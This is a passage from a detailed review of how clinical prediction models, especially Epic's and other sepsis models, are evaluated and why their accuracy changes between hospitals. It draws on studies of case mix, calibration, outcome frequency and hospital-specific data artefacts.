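Hospital software produces dozens or hundreds of sepsis risk scores during a patient's stay. An encounter-level evaluation uses one score per stay, usually the highest, and checks it against whether the patient developed sepsis. A prediction-level evaluation checks every score, or one from each hour, against whether sepsis followed within a set time, called the horizon.

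*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint by Marcelle Tuttle and colleagues, reports both encounter-level and prediction-level tests of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area Tufts Medicine hospitals. The model ran silently, as supplied by Epic and without local training. The encounter-level test used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay for patients who never developed it. For the prediction-level test, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, at every hour from the second onwards, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

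| | Per hospitalisation | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true alert | about 6 | about 24 |

Suppose a model scores two patients every hour. The first develops sepsis at hour 20, after scoring above the threshold only at hours 18 and 19. The second never develops sepsis but scores above the threshold for ten hours, so a nurse may see twelve alerts in total. If we count by patient, the model detected the only case of sepsis and raised one false alarm, so its sensitivity is 100% and its PPV is 50%. If we count by prediction, and an alert is correct when sepsis follows within eight hours, the model gave two of eight possible correct alerts and ten false ones, so its sensitivity is 25% and its PPV is 17%.

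Using only the highest score makes a model look better because it ignores repeated false alarms. Two other features of the test at Tufts also helped the model's results. High scores more than eight hours before sepsis did not count against it, and patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. In the hourly test, these patients soon left the comparison when they went home, so the model had to rank the sicker patients who remained.

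Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. For example, an alert nine hours before sepsis is too early to count as correct, but it mutes the model until one hour before onset. The figure probably overstates the harm to patients, since a nurse who responded to the first alert may already be watching the patient closely. Muting also spares staff many alarms. In a simulation on Berlin intensive care records, a four-hour mute cut alarms for patients without sepsis from about one every two hours to one every seven.

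The four-system study also scored individual predictions and found much higher AUROCs, 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon and 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour one. The horizon can hardly be the main reason, because Tufts's eight hours lies between the two. Nor can the live alerts in the four systems, because Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 in a silent test with an eight-hour horizon. Other differences are more likely to matter:

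- The four systems and Mass General Brigham had trained the model on their own records, and Tufts had not.
- Tufts dated sepsis with a short bedside score for breathing, blood pressure and alertness. The four systems used the full organ dysfunction score, which includes laboratory results.
- Tufts calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so a model gained nothing from giving higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis occurred. The four-system study reported one AUROC for all predictions together.
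- The four systems discarded first-hour scores from patients without a blood count. At Tufts, such scores could enter the first hourly check.

The published figures do not show how much each difference contributed.

Judging a model by each patient's highest score can also make it look worse than it is, because the longer a patient stays, the more chances there are for a high score to occur at random. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) applied models trained on American data to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. When the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time other patients took to develop it, the AUROC for the highest score rose by 0.08. They recommend judging every prediction over the whole stay, because staff monitor patients continuously.

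The same effect probably distorted the Michigan results. Patients with sepsis there met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without it stayed a median of 86 hours. When the researchers stopped counting scores at any point before discharge, many patients without sepsis therefore had far longer to reach a high score, which may be why the AUROC fell below 0.5. When they counted scores until discharge, patients with sepsis had more time instead, because they stayed a median of 268 hours. The true effect of timing is therefore probably smaller than the fall in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.47.

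### What must match before two figures are comparable

The studies of the Epic model differ on nearly every choice that affects the result.

| | Michigan, 2024 | Mass General Brigham | Tufts | Four systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 1 | Version 2, locally trained | Version 2, as supplied | Version 2, locally trained |
| Patients | Admitted only | Admitted and emergency | Admitted and emergency | Admitted and emergency |
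| Sepsis definition | Surveillance criteria or SEP-1 | Three, separately | Sepsis-3, bedside score | Sepsis-3, full score |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.47 to 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| AUROC per prediction | Not reported | 0.84 (Sepsis-3, 8 hours) | 0.62 (8 hours) | 0.75 to 0.86 (4 hours) |

Two AUROCs are comparable only if both studies included the same kinds of patient, defined sepsis and its onset time the same way, and stopped counting scores at the same point. Both studies must also have used the same unit of analysis, the same prediction horizon if they evaluated each prediction separately, and the same rules for handling early scores and long stays. Comparing PPVs also requires similar sepsis rates and equivalent thresholds, and the same rules for muting alerts if PPV is calculated per alert.

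The four-system study's comparison of versions 1 and 2 met these conditions, so it is much stronger evidence than any comparison of separate papers. To find out whether a model does worse on its own patients than in a published study, a hospital has to repeat that study's method on its own records.

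## How often do other clinical models lose performance at a new hospital?

Clinical prediction models usually rank patients less well when researchers test them outside the setting where they were built. The typical loss is modest, and smaller than that of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. But a single model can range from excellent to useless depending on the hospital, and researchers have not tested most published models outside their original setting.

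### Reviews of published tests

In the largest review, *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (2021), Wessler, Nelson and colleagues searched for published external validations of 1,382 models listed in a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. They found 2,030 validations, but 807 of the models (58%) had none.

The median AUROC was 0.77 in the original studies and 0.73 in the external ones. The review measures loss as a share of the AUROC's distance above 0.5 (chance), so a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is a loss of 10%. On this scale the median loss was 11%. A quarter of the validations showed a loss of more than 32%, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 2.7%. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model lost more than 40% between Epic's own tests and the average of the outside tests.

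The paper also states that 81% of the validations found a lower AUROC than the original study, which cannot be right if a quarter of them found a gain. The 81% appears to include validations of models with no published original AUROC. Among validations that can be compared with an original AUROC, the paper counts 795 with a loss and 352 without, so the correct figure is probably 69%.

Clinicians on the team rated how closely the patients in each validation resembled those in the original study, considering setting, admission criteria, treatments, period and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related patients, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. Only 7% of the rated validations involved closely related patients.

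These figures are biased in both directions. Developers often measure the original AUROC on the same patients they used to build the model, so part of the apparent loss is overfitting that a proper internal validation would have revealed. In the other direction, developers who validated their own model in the article that introduced it reported results about 10 percentage points better on the review's scale than unrelated teams did, although the gap shrank to 5.5 points after adjustment for other factors and could then be due to chance. The models that nobody had validated also came from smaller datasets (a median of 1,227 patients, against 2,130 for the others), so they are probably more overfitted. Chance widens the spread of results, since half of the validations had 68 or fewer patients with the outcome, and a common recommendation is at least 100.

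A newer review, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), found 572 studies that had built a machine learning model to predict deterioration in intensive care. Of these, 84 (14.7%) had tested the model at a hospital that supplied none of the original data. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, with outlying studies given little weight. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.39.

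This average could be too high or too low. Where a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best on the original data, which tends to exaggerate the loss. But teams that plan an external test may build sturdier models than teams that do not, which would make the average loss look too small. The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 84 studies, 70 used one or both of two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, and MIMIC contains patients from a single Boston hospital. A model can also fail seriously with only a small drop in AUROC. In a 2019 sepsis prediction contest, the entries' AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, their predictions there scored worse than making no predictions.

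### How often would using a model do harm?

A lower AUROC can come from a narrower case mix or from errors in the model. Published reviews cannot separate the two causes without the patients' records. For *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues therefore used patient records from 17 clinical trials to run 158 new validations of 104 models from the Tufts registry.

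The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. For each validation, Gulati and colleagues also calculated the AUROC the model would have had if its predicted risks had all been correct for the trial's patients. This figure depends only on how widely the predicted risks are spread, and would be 0.5 if every patient had the same predicted risk. Its median was 0.68. They attribute about half of the fall to a narrower case mix and half to errors in the models, although these medians suggest that case mix accounts for somewhat more than half. Among models for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), case mix explained nearly all of the fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

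The predicted risks were also inaccurate. The median calibration slope was 0.64, which means the predictions were too extreme. The average error was about half the outcome rate, so in a group where 10% of patients have the outcome, predictions would be off by about 5 percentage points on average.

To estimate the consequences, the researchers compared each model's net benefit with that of treating every patient and of treating none, which they could do for 132 of the validations. They called a model harmful at a given threshold if either policy had a higher net benefit.

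| Threshold for treatment | Validations in which the model was harmful |
|---|---|
| Half the outcome rate | 55% |
| Equal to the outcome rate | 8% |
| Twice the outcome rate | 44% |
| At least one threshold between half and twice the rate | 91% |

The results differ so much because a model helps most when the right decision for an average patient is unclear. Suppose 10% of patients have the outcome and treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 5%. Treating everyone is then a good policy, and a model can improve on it only by correctly identifying the few patients whose risk is below 5%. If its predictions are too extreme, it estimates a risk below 5% for some patients who should be treated.

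The 91% overstates the danger to a hospital, which would normally use one threshold rather than the whole range. Gulati and colleagues say this way of counting may be too pessimistic. Their trials were also old and enrolled a narrower range of patients than ordinary practice. The most relevant finding for a hospital is that models seldom did harm when used with a threshold near the average risk, but did harm about half the time when used to single out patients at unusually low or high risk.

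### Sepsis models in Boston, Berlin and Amsterdam

Do and colleagues trained a neural network to predict sepsis within six hours, using 67,056 stays in MIMIC-IV, a recent version of the Boston database. Across all hourly predictions, its AUROC was 0.84 on Boston patients not used in training and 0.67 on 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units in Berlin.

False alarms also became more frequent. With the threshold set to detect 80% of cases, a patient without sepsis triggered an alarm about every four hours in Boston and every two hours in Berlin. The network also lost some of its advantage over logistic regression, which matched or beat it in Berlin at some prediction horizons.

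Part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.67 comes from how the model was tested. Patients without sepsis are usually at their healthiest just before they leave intensive care, so those hours are easy to rank as low risk. When the researchers cut these patients' records short to match the time other patients developed sepsis, the AUROC fell by 0.06 in Boston and hardly changed in Berlin, which narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.11.

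The two hospitals also counted cases differently. The Berlin data contained no laboratory cultures, so the researchers took three days of antibiotics as the sign of suspected infection. Only 74% of the Boston patients with sepsis had received antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter of them would not have counted as cases in Berlin.

In earlier tests by some of the same researchers, models trained on MIMIC-IV lost 0.07 on Swiss data, 0.09 on Dutch data and 0.10 on data from other American hospitals. The largest loss was within the United States, so these results do not support assuming that a model is safe to use at other hospitals in the same country.

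In September 2026, Tan, Froese and colleagues published *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*. They studied a neural network that predicts septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low despite fluids. Using about 50,000 intensive care admissions from Boston and 22,000 from Amsterdam, they trained the network on each city's patients separately and on both together, and tested each single-city version in the other city.

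| Training data | AUROC in Boston | AUROC in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Other hospital | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Both hospitals | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The model trained in Amsterdam was barely useful in Boston, while the one trained in Boston kept much more of its accuracy in Amsterdam. The Boston model was trained on more than twice as many admissions and about ten times as many cases of septic shock. The 0.83 comes from the 2019 study that introduced the network and the other figures come from the new study, so the comparison with 0.83 is less exact than it appears in the table.

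The Boston model had an AUROC of 0.77 in Amsterdam, but at the threshold the researchers chose, only about 1% of the patients it flagged there had septic shock. Even the model trained in Amsterdam reached only 2%. These percentages were low because septic shock was rare in Amsterdam, where 0.55% of hourly records counted as positive, compared with 8.8% in Boston.

### Models that stayed accurate

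Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model, is one of the best-documented successes. After Duke put it into routine use, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* cautioned that experience at a single centre might not carry over to other settings. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, then ran the model on past records from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The records covered 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals and two freestanding. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

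This is strong evidence that the model ranks emergency patients well at Summa. Measuring how much accuracy it lost on leaving Duke would require a Duke figure calculated in the same way on the same kinds of patient. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.18 to 0.25, so a hospital using the model should expect many false alerts. The researchers were also not independent of the model. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, lists authors from Duke, Summa and a company called Cohere Med, and some of the Duke authors had written software licensed to that company.

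The other example concerns delirium, a sudden state of confusion that is common among older hospital patients and often missed by staff. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built a model that combines data from the patient's record with information extracted from clinical notes. The hospital trained it on admissions between 2016 and 2020, according to OR Manager's *Machine learning quadruples delirium detection in hospitalized older adults* (2025). It then used the model in live care, and *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* reports a fourfold increase in the rate at which staff detected delirium.

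In 2026 *JAMA Network Open* published a test of the model running live, without retraining, at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, gives an AUROC of 0.91 there and 0.94 at the original hospital. The PPV was higher at Morningside (25.9% against 19.4%), which may be because its patients were about three years older and delirium was more common.

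The AUROC of 0.91 is harder to interpret because it was measured while the model was in use. After Morningside introduced the model, staff detected delirium in 20% of patients, up from 9%. If staff assessed flagged patients more carefully than others, they would have missed a larger share of the delirium in unflagged patients, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

Both models had an easier ranking task than the intensive care models. Sepsis Watch scored nearly everyone who came to an emergency department, including many people with minor problems, and the delirium model scored patients aged 60 or over outside intensive care. The Berlin model had to find sepsis among patients who were all seriously ill. The choice of patients had a similar effect on version 2 of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham.

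Both tests also had ties to the models' developers. Duke's team took part in the Summa test, and Morningside belongs to the same health system as Mount Sinai Hospital, so those two hospitals may keep records in similar ways. Two cases are too few to show which of these features mattered.

### Does training on several hospitals help?

Duke built Sepsis Watch on its own patients and the delirium model was trained at one hospital, so neither success depended on training at many sites. Epic built version 1 of its model on records from three health systems, and it still lost performance.

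Tan and colleagues made a more direct comparison. In Boston, a model trained on patients from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a model trained only on Amsterdam patients. In Amsterdam, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a model trained only on Boston patients. In both cities, a model trained only on local patients did better still. The experiment shows that including a hospital's own records in training helps. Because both hospitals contributed training data, it leaves open whether the combined model would have worked better at a third hospital.

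Tan and colleagues also tested the combined model on patients from both hospitals at once. The AUROC was 0.86, higher than in either city alone, probably because septic shock was 16 times as frequent in the Boston records. A model can therefore rank many pairs of patients correctly just by giving Boston patients higher scores, much as some chest X-ray models learned to recognise the hospital. A doctor in either city only has to compare patients in the same hospital, so the separate AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.84 are the relevant ones.

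Among models trained on several hospitals and then tested at new ones, eCARTv5 had the best result, keeping an AUROC above 0.8 in all three outside health systems. Its developers did not report results for a version trained on a single hospital, so it is unclear how much the variety of the training data contributed.

### Why a good average can mislead a hospital

Averages over many sites are useful for judging how common a problem is, but much less useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on a particular model. An example from Riley and colleagues shows this for a model that estimates the chance that a patient with suspicious symptoms has a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Researchers validated the model in 12 studies with 10,014 patients in total, of whom 19% had a clot.

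They measured calibration with the ratio of expected to observed cases, the inverse of the O:E ratio, so a value above 1 means the model overestimates risk. The average across the studies was 1.02, which is almost perfect. But the individual studies differed widely, and chance explained only about 3% of the variation between their results.

The 95% confidence interval, which covers plausible values of the average, ran from 0.79 to 1.32. The 95% prediction interval, which covers the values a new site is likely to have, ran from 0.38 to 2.72. If a hospital has 100 patients with a clot, the model might predict as few as 38 or as many as 272. Doctors relying on the model could send home patients who need a scan if it predicts too few clots, or order many unnecessary scans if it predicts too many. The model was also mediocre at ranking patients by risk, with a prediction interval for the AUROC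 of 0.64 to 0.73. Riley and colleagues judged the model inadequate without improvement.

The Wells score, an established rule for diagnosing the same condition, failed in a similar way. Specialists developed it for hospital outpatients, and 3% of the outpatients it classed as low risk had a clot. When other researchers applied it in general practice, 12% of low-risk patients had a clot, too many for a doctor to rule one out based on a low score.

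Studying more sites gives a more precise estimate of a model's average performance, but it does not reduce the variation between sites. Riley and colleagues also examined QRISK2, the British cardiovascular model, in 364 general practices. Its average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

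## Why does the same model perform differently in different hospitals?

Hospitals differ in the patients they admit, how often those patients have the outcome, how staff test, treat and record them, and what equipment is available. Some of these differences only lower a model's AUROC, some only make its predicted risks inaccurate, and some do both. A hospital needs to know which problem it has, because recalibration can correct the predicted risks but does not change the order in which a model ranks patients.

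Statisticians write X for a patient's predictors and Y for the outcome. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of change between hospitals. In a covariate shift, the mix of predictor values, P(X), changes. In a concept shift, the risk for patients with the same predictor values, P(Y | X), changes. In a third kind, label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but the mix of predictor values stays the same among patients with the outcome and among those without it.

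| Cause | Discrimination | Calibration | Can recalibration repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix (covariate shift) | Rises or falls | Holds if the model was right for every type of patient | There is no error to repair |
| Outcome frequency (label shift) | Holds | Risks too high or too low for everyone | Yes |
| Changed relations (concept shift) | Usually falls | Fails, often unevenly | In part |
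| Missing or late data | Falls, and some patients have no usable score | Often fails | No |
| Markers of the hospital | Falls | Fails | Only the predicted risks |

### Case mix

A model can predict every patient's risk correctly and still have a much lower AUROC at one hospital than at another. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, and the model's predicted risks are exactly right at both.

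| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 500 patients at 5% (25 have the outcome) | 500 patients at 20% (100 have the outcome) |
| Higher-risk half | 500 patients at 45% (225 have the outcome) | 500 patients at 30% (150 have the outcome) |
| All patients with the outcome | 250 | 250 |
| Calibration | Perfect | Perfect |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has the outcome and one who doesn't, in which the model gives the patient with the outcome the higher risk. Ties count as half. At hospital A, the model ranks 57% of pairs correctly and ties 39%, so the AUROC is about 0.77. At hospital B, it ranks 32% correctly and ties 49%, so the AUROC is 0.57. The outcome is equally common at both hospitals and the predictions are equally accurate, so the AUROC is lower at B only because its patients are more alike.

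Recalibration cannot raise the 0.57, because the risks are already correct. Only new predictors that separate B's patients better could raise it. The model is also less useful at B. If doctors treat patients with a risk of 10% or more, using the model spares 500 people from treatment at A, but everyone at B meets that threshold, so doctors could make the same decisions there without a model.

A hospital can check for this problem by comparing the standard deviation of the linear predictor (the model's log-odds for each patient) between the original and the new patients, as *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.37 at A and 0.27 at B.

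Real hospitals differ in the same way, though less neatly. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. At other centres, 10% of patients had a malignant tumour and the AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93.

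The type of illness can matter as much as its severity. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems. It performed better at Emory and MetroHealth, where 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, than at Michigan and Oregon, where 39% and 44% did. Sepsis that starts outside hospital is probably easier to recognise than sepsis that develops in a patient who is already seriously ill. Four systems are too few to confirm this explanation, because Michigan and Oregon also had longer stays and more sepsis.

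### Outcome frequency

Now suppose that the outcome is less common at the new hospital, but that patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it. For a patient with predictors X,

odds of the outcome = [P(X | outcome) / P(X | no outcome)] × overall odds of the outcome

The fraction in brackets is the same at both hospitals, so if the overall odds halve, every patient's odds halve. A predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, so the true odds are 0.125, which is a risk of 11%. For a predicted risk of 50%, the true risk is 33%. The model still ranks patients in the same order and the AUROC does not change, but the model now overestimates everyone's risk, and a smaller share of its alerts are correct. Subtracting 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, from every patient's predicted log-odds corrects the error completely.

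*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) reports a similar case, involving a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 0.708 on the patients used to build it and 0.718 on 100 patients elsewhere. In the new patients, the calibration slope was 1.13, close to the ideal of 1, but the intercept was −1.04, so their true odds of lung inflammation were only about a third of those predicted. Because there were only 25 cases, the confidence interval for the new AUROC was wide (0.58 to 0.83), so a moderate loss of discrimination is still possible.

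*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* (2024) tested a model from the American Framingham study on 17,852 people in the Norwegian HUNT study. The model ranked people by risk about as well as new models built on the Norwegian data, but it overestimated their risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher predicted risks. After a simple recalibration, its net benefit was close to that of the best new model.

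### Prognosis and diagnosis

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) connects the two examples above to the direction of cause and effect. In prognosis, the predictors usually help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol help cause a heart attack. When the mix of patients changes, the risk for a given type of patient stays the same, so the model stays calibrated but its AUROC changes. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the predictors, as a heart attack causes chest pain. When the disease becomes more or less common, patients who have it still look the same, so the AUROC stays the same but the model is no longer calibrated.

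Van Amsterdam tested this idea on 1,170 external validations of 342 models from the cardiovascular review by Wessler and colleagues. The relative change in AUROC had about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The review also contained no calibration figures, so the half of the theory about calibration remains untested.

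The proof for prognosis also assumes that the model gives the right risk for every combination of predictors, which is a stricter condition than ordinary calibration. A model that underestimates risk in old patients and overestimates it in young ones can be right on average at one hospital and wrong on average at another with more old patients. Many models also use both causes and effects of the illness as predictors. Sepsis models, for example, use age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and temperature, which sepsis changes. A hospital using such a model should not count on either discrimination or calibration staying stable.

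Van Amsterdam argues from this theory that if a model's AUROC and calibration are both the same at a second hospital, the two hospitals were probably too similar for the external validation to reveal much. A change in only one of the two measures is more reassuring.

Testing a model only in hospitals with similar patient outcomes can hide large errors elsewhere. Bertsimas and colleagues trained models to predict whether cancer would return within five years after surgeons removed bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, where the models were trained, about 22% of patients treated with surgery alone survived five years without a recurrence. The models' average error was below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the survival figures were 25% and 24%. In Graz, Austria, where 62% survived without a recurrence, the error was nearly 35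 points.

Case mix does not fully explain the error in Graz. Patients there had fewer liver tumours (1.1 on average, compared with 2.9 at Johns Hopkins), but the models already used the number of tumours as a predictor. Either the hospitals differed in something not included among the predictors, or the models, built on 157 patients, were wrong for patients like those in Graz.

### Changed relations between predictors and outcome

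Two patients with identical records can face different risks at different hospitals, partly because hospitals treat patients differently. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which researchers looked for the cause of poor calibration. In one case, a model overestimated the risk of delirium in intensive care patients in several countries, probably because the units had different admission policies and sedated patients differently. Sedation affects whether a patient develops delirium, so the same admission data implied different risks in different units.

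The same entry in a record can also mean different things in different settings. One model of prostate cancer risk used data from a screening trial in which staff asked every participant about family history. In ordinary practice, doctors may note it only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in clinical records than it did in the trial, and the model gives it too little weight.

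Individual clinicians also differ in how they record patient information. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. A later survey showed that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and that some had asked about it more thoroughly than others.

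A model can perform worse at a new hospital because measurements there are more accurate. If staff at the original hospital measured blood pressure carelessly, the random errors would have weakened its apparent link with the outcome. The model would then give blood pressure too little weight at a hospital that measures it well.

If predictors relate differently to the outcome at a new hospital, both discrimination and calibration can suffer, and recalibration repairs only part of the damage. A new intercept corrects the average risk and a new slope corrects the spread, but neither changes how the model ranks patients by risk. If family history deserves twice as much weight at the new hospital, an analyst has to re-estimate that weight. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted the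 intercept. The models were developed on younger patients, and the links between dementia and predictors such as cholesterol vary with age.

Swaminathan and colleagues also warn against recalibrating a model before anyone knows why it performs poorly. If a model of cancer recurrence does badly at a second hospital because the pathologists there grade tumours differently, an analyst could recalibrate it to the local grades. But if the hospital is about to adopt the first hospital's grading system, the original model will soon perform better, even for the patients whose data were used in the recalibration. They accept that finding the cause takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack, and argue that even a partial explanation helps.

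### Predictors that record what clinicians did

Some predictors depend more on staff decisions than on the patient's body. Sicker patients get more tests, so the amount of data in a record is a sign of illness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class.

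The timing of a test can also indicate how sick a patient is. Hospitals usually draw routine blood samples early in the morning so that doctors have the results for their rounds. A sample taken at another hour often means that somebody was worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) reports that the hour at which staff order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that arose partly because staff tested sicker patients more often. Researchers had first attributed the rhythm to the body clock.

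A model's predictions can depend on local routines. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, while nurses at another order it for everyone who arrives in the emergency department. A model trained at the first hospital will assign a higher risk to patients with a lactate order. At the second, it will therefore raise the score of every emergency patient, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Recalibration can lower the average predicted risk, but it can't restore the lost discrimination, because the order no longer helps to distinguish one emergency patient from another.

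Missing data cause a similar problem. Without a blood count, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, and some patients developed sepsis before they had a blood count. The share of sepsis cases affected varied widely among the four health systems. The last row of the table counts these cases as missed, at the threshold that otherwise detected 60% of cases.

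| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC without these cases | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity with these cases counted as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but that figure excludes the one in five sepsis cases there that had no usable score. Wong and colleagues attribute such differences to workflow, patient numbers and access to a laboratory. The same patient could therefore have a reliable score at a hospital that takes blood on arrival and none at a hospital where blood tests wait until a doctor is free. Adjusting the model's risks cannot help a patient who has no score, so the hospital would have to test blood sooner or use another screening method in the first hour.

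### Different services in one hospital

Similar differences can arise within a single hospital. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) analysed 218,715 episodes of care at a 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca, 11,864 of them with sepsis, in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*. A team of specialists had confirmed each sepsis case at the time, so every service used the same definition.

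The researchers compared 61 measurements between patients with and without sepsis in each service. In the emergency department, 58 of them (95%) differed significantly, compared with 23 (38%) in intensive care. Only lactate differed significantly in all nine services. C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of inflammation, did not separate the two groups in the infectious diseases service or in intensive care, where many patients without sepsis are likely to have raised levels.

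Some of the gap between 95% and 38% is probably due to sample size, because a small difference is easier to detect in a service with many patients, and the study included services with as few as 90 sepsis episodes. The AUROCs are better evidence because they do not automatically rise with the number of patients.

| | Emergency department | Surgical wards | Medical wards | Critical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
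| BIAlert (the hospital's machine learning model) | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.880 | 0.857 |
| qSOFA (a short bedside score) | 0.631 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.459 |

The AUROC of NEWS also fell, from 0.792 in the emergency department to 0.459 in critical care, although the critical care estimates are imprecise. BIAlert's loss of 0.12 is as large as many losses measured between hospitals, even though the hospital had trained the model on patients from all its services. A single AUROC for a whole hospital can therefore hide a ward where the model does much worse. Several of the researchers had also developed BIAlert, so an independent test of the comparison would be useful.

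### Markers of the hospital

A model can also learn to recognise where a patient's data came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

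They trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on images it had not seen. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

| Training images | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

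The network trained on both sets had an AUROC of 0.931 on test images from Mount Sinai and NIH, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC within either hospital alone was also far below 0.931. Zech and colleagues showed why by ranking the same test images by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which put every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. This ranking used no information from the X-rays, yet had an AUROC of 0.861.

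A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which looked different across hospitals. But the token wasn't necessary, since most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

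To test whether networks used this information, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
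| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

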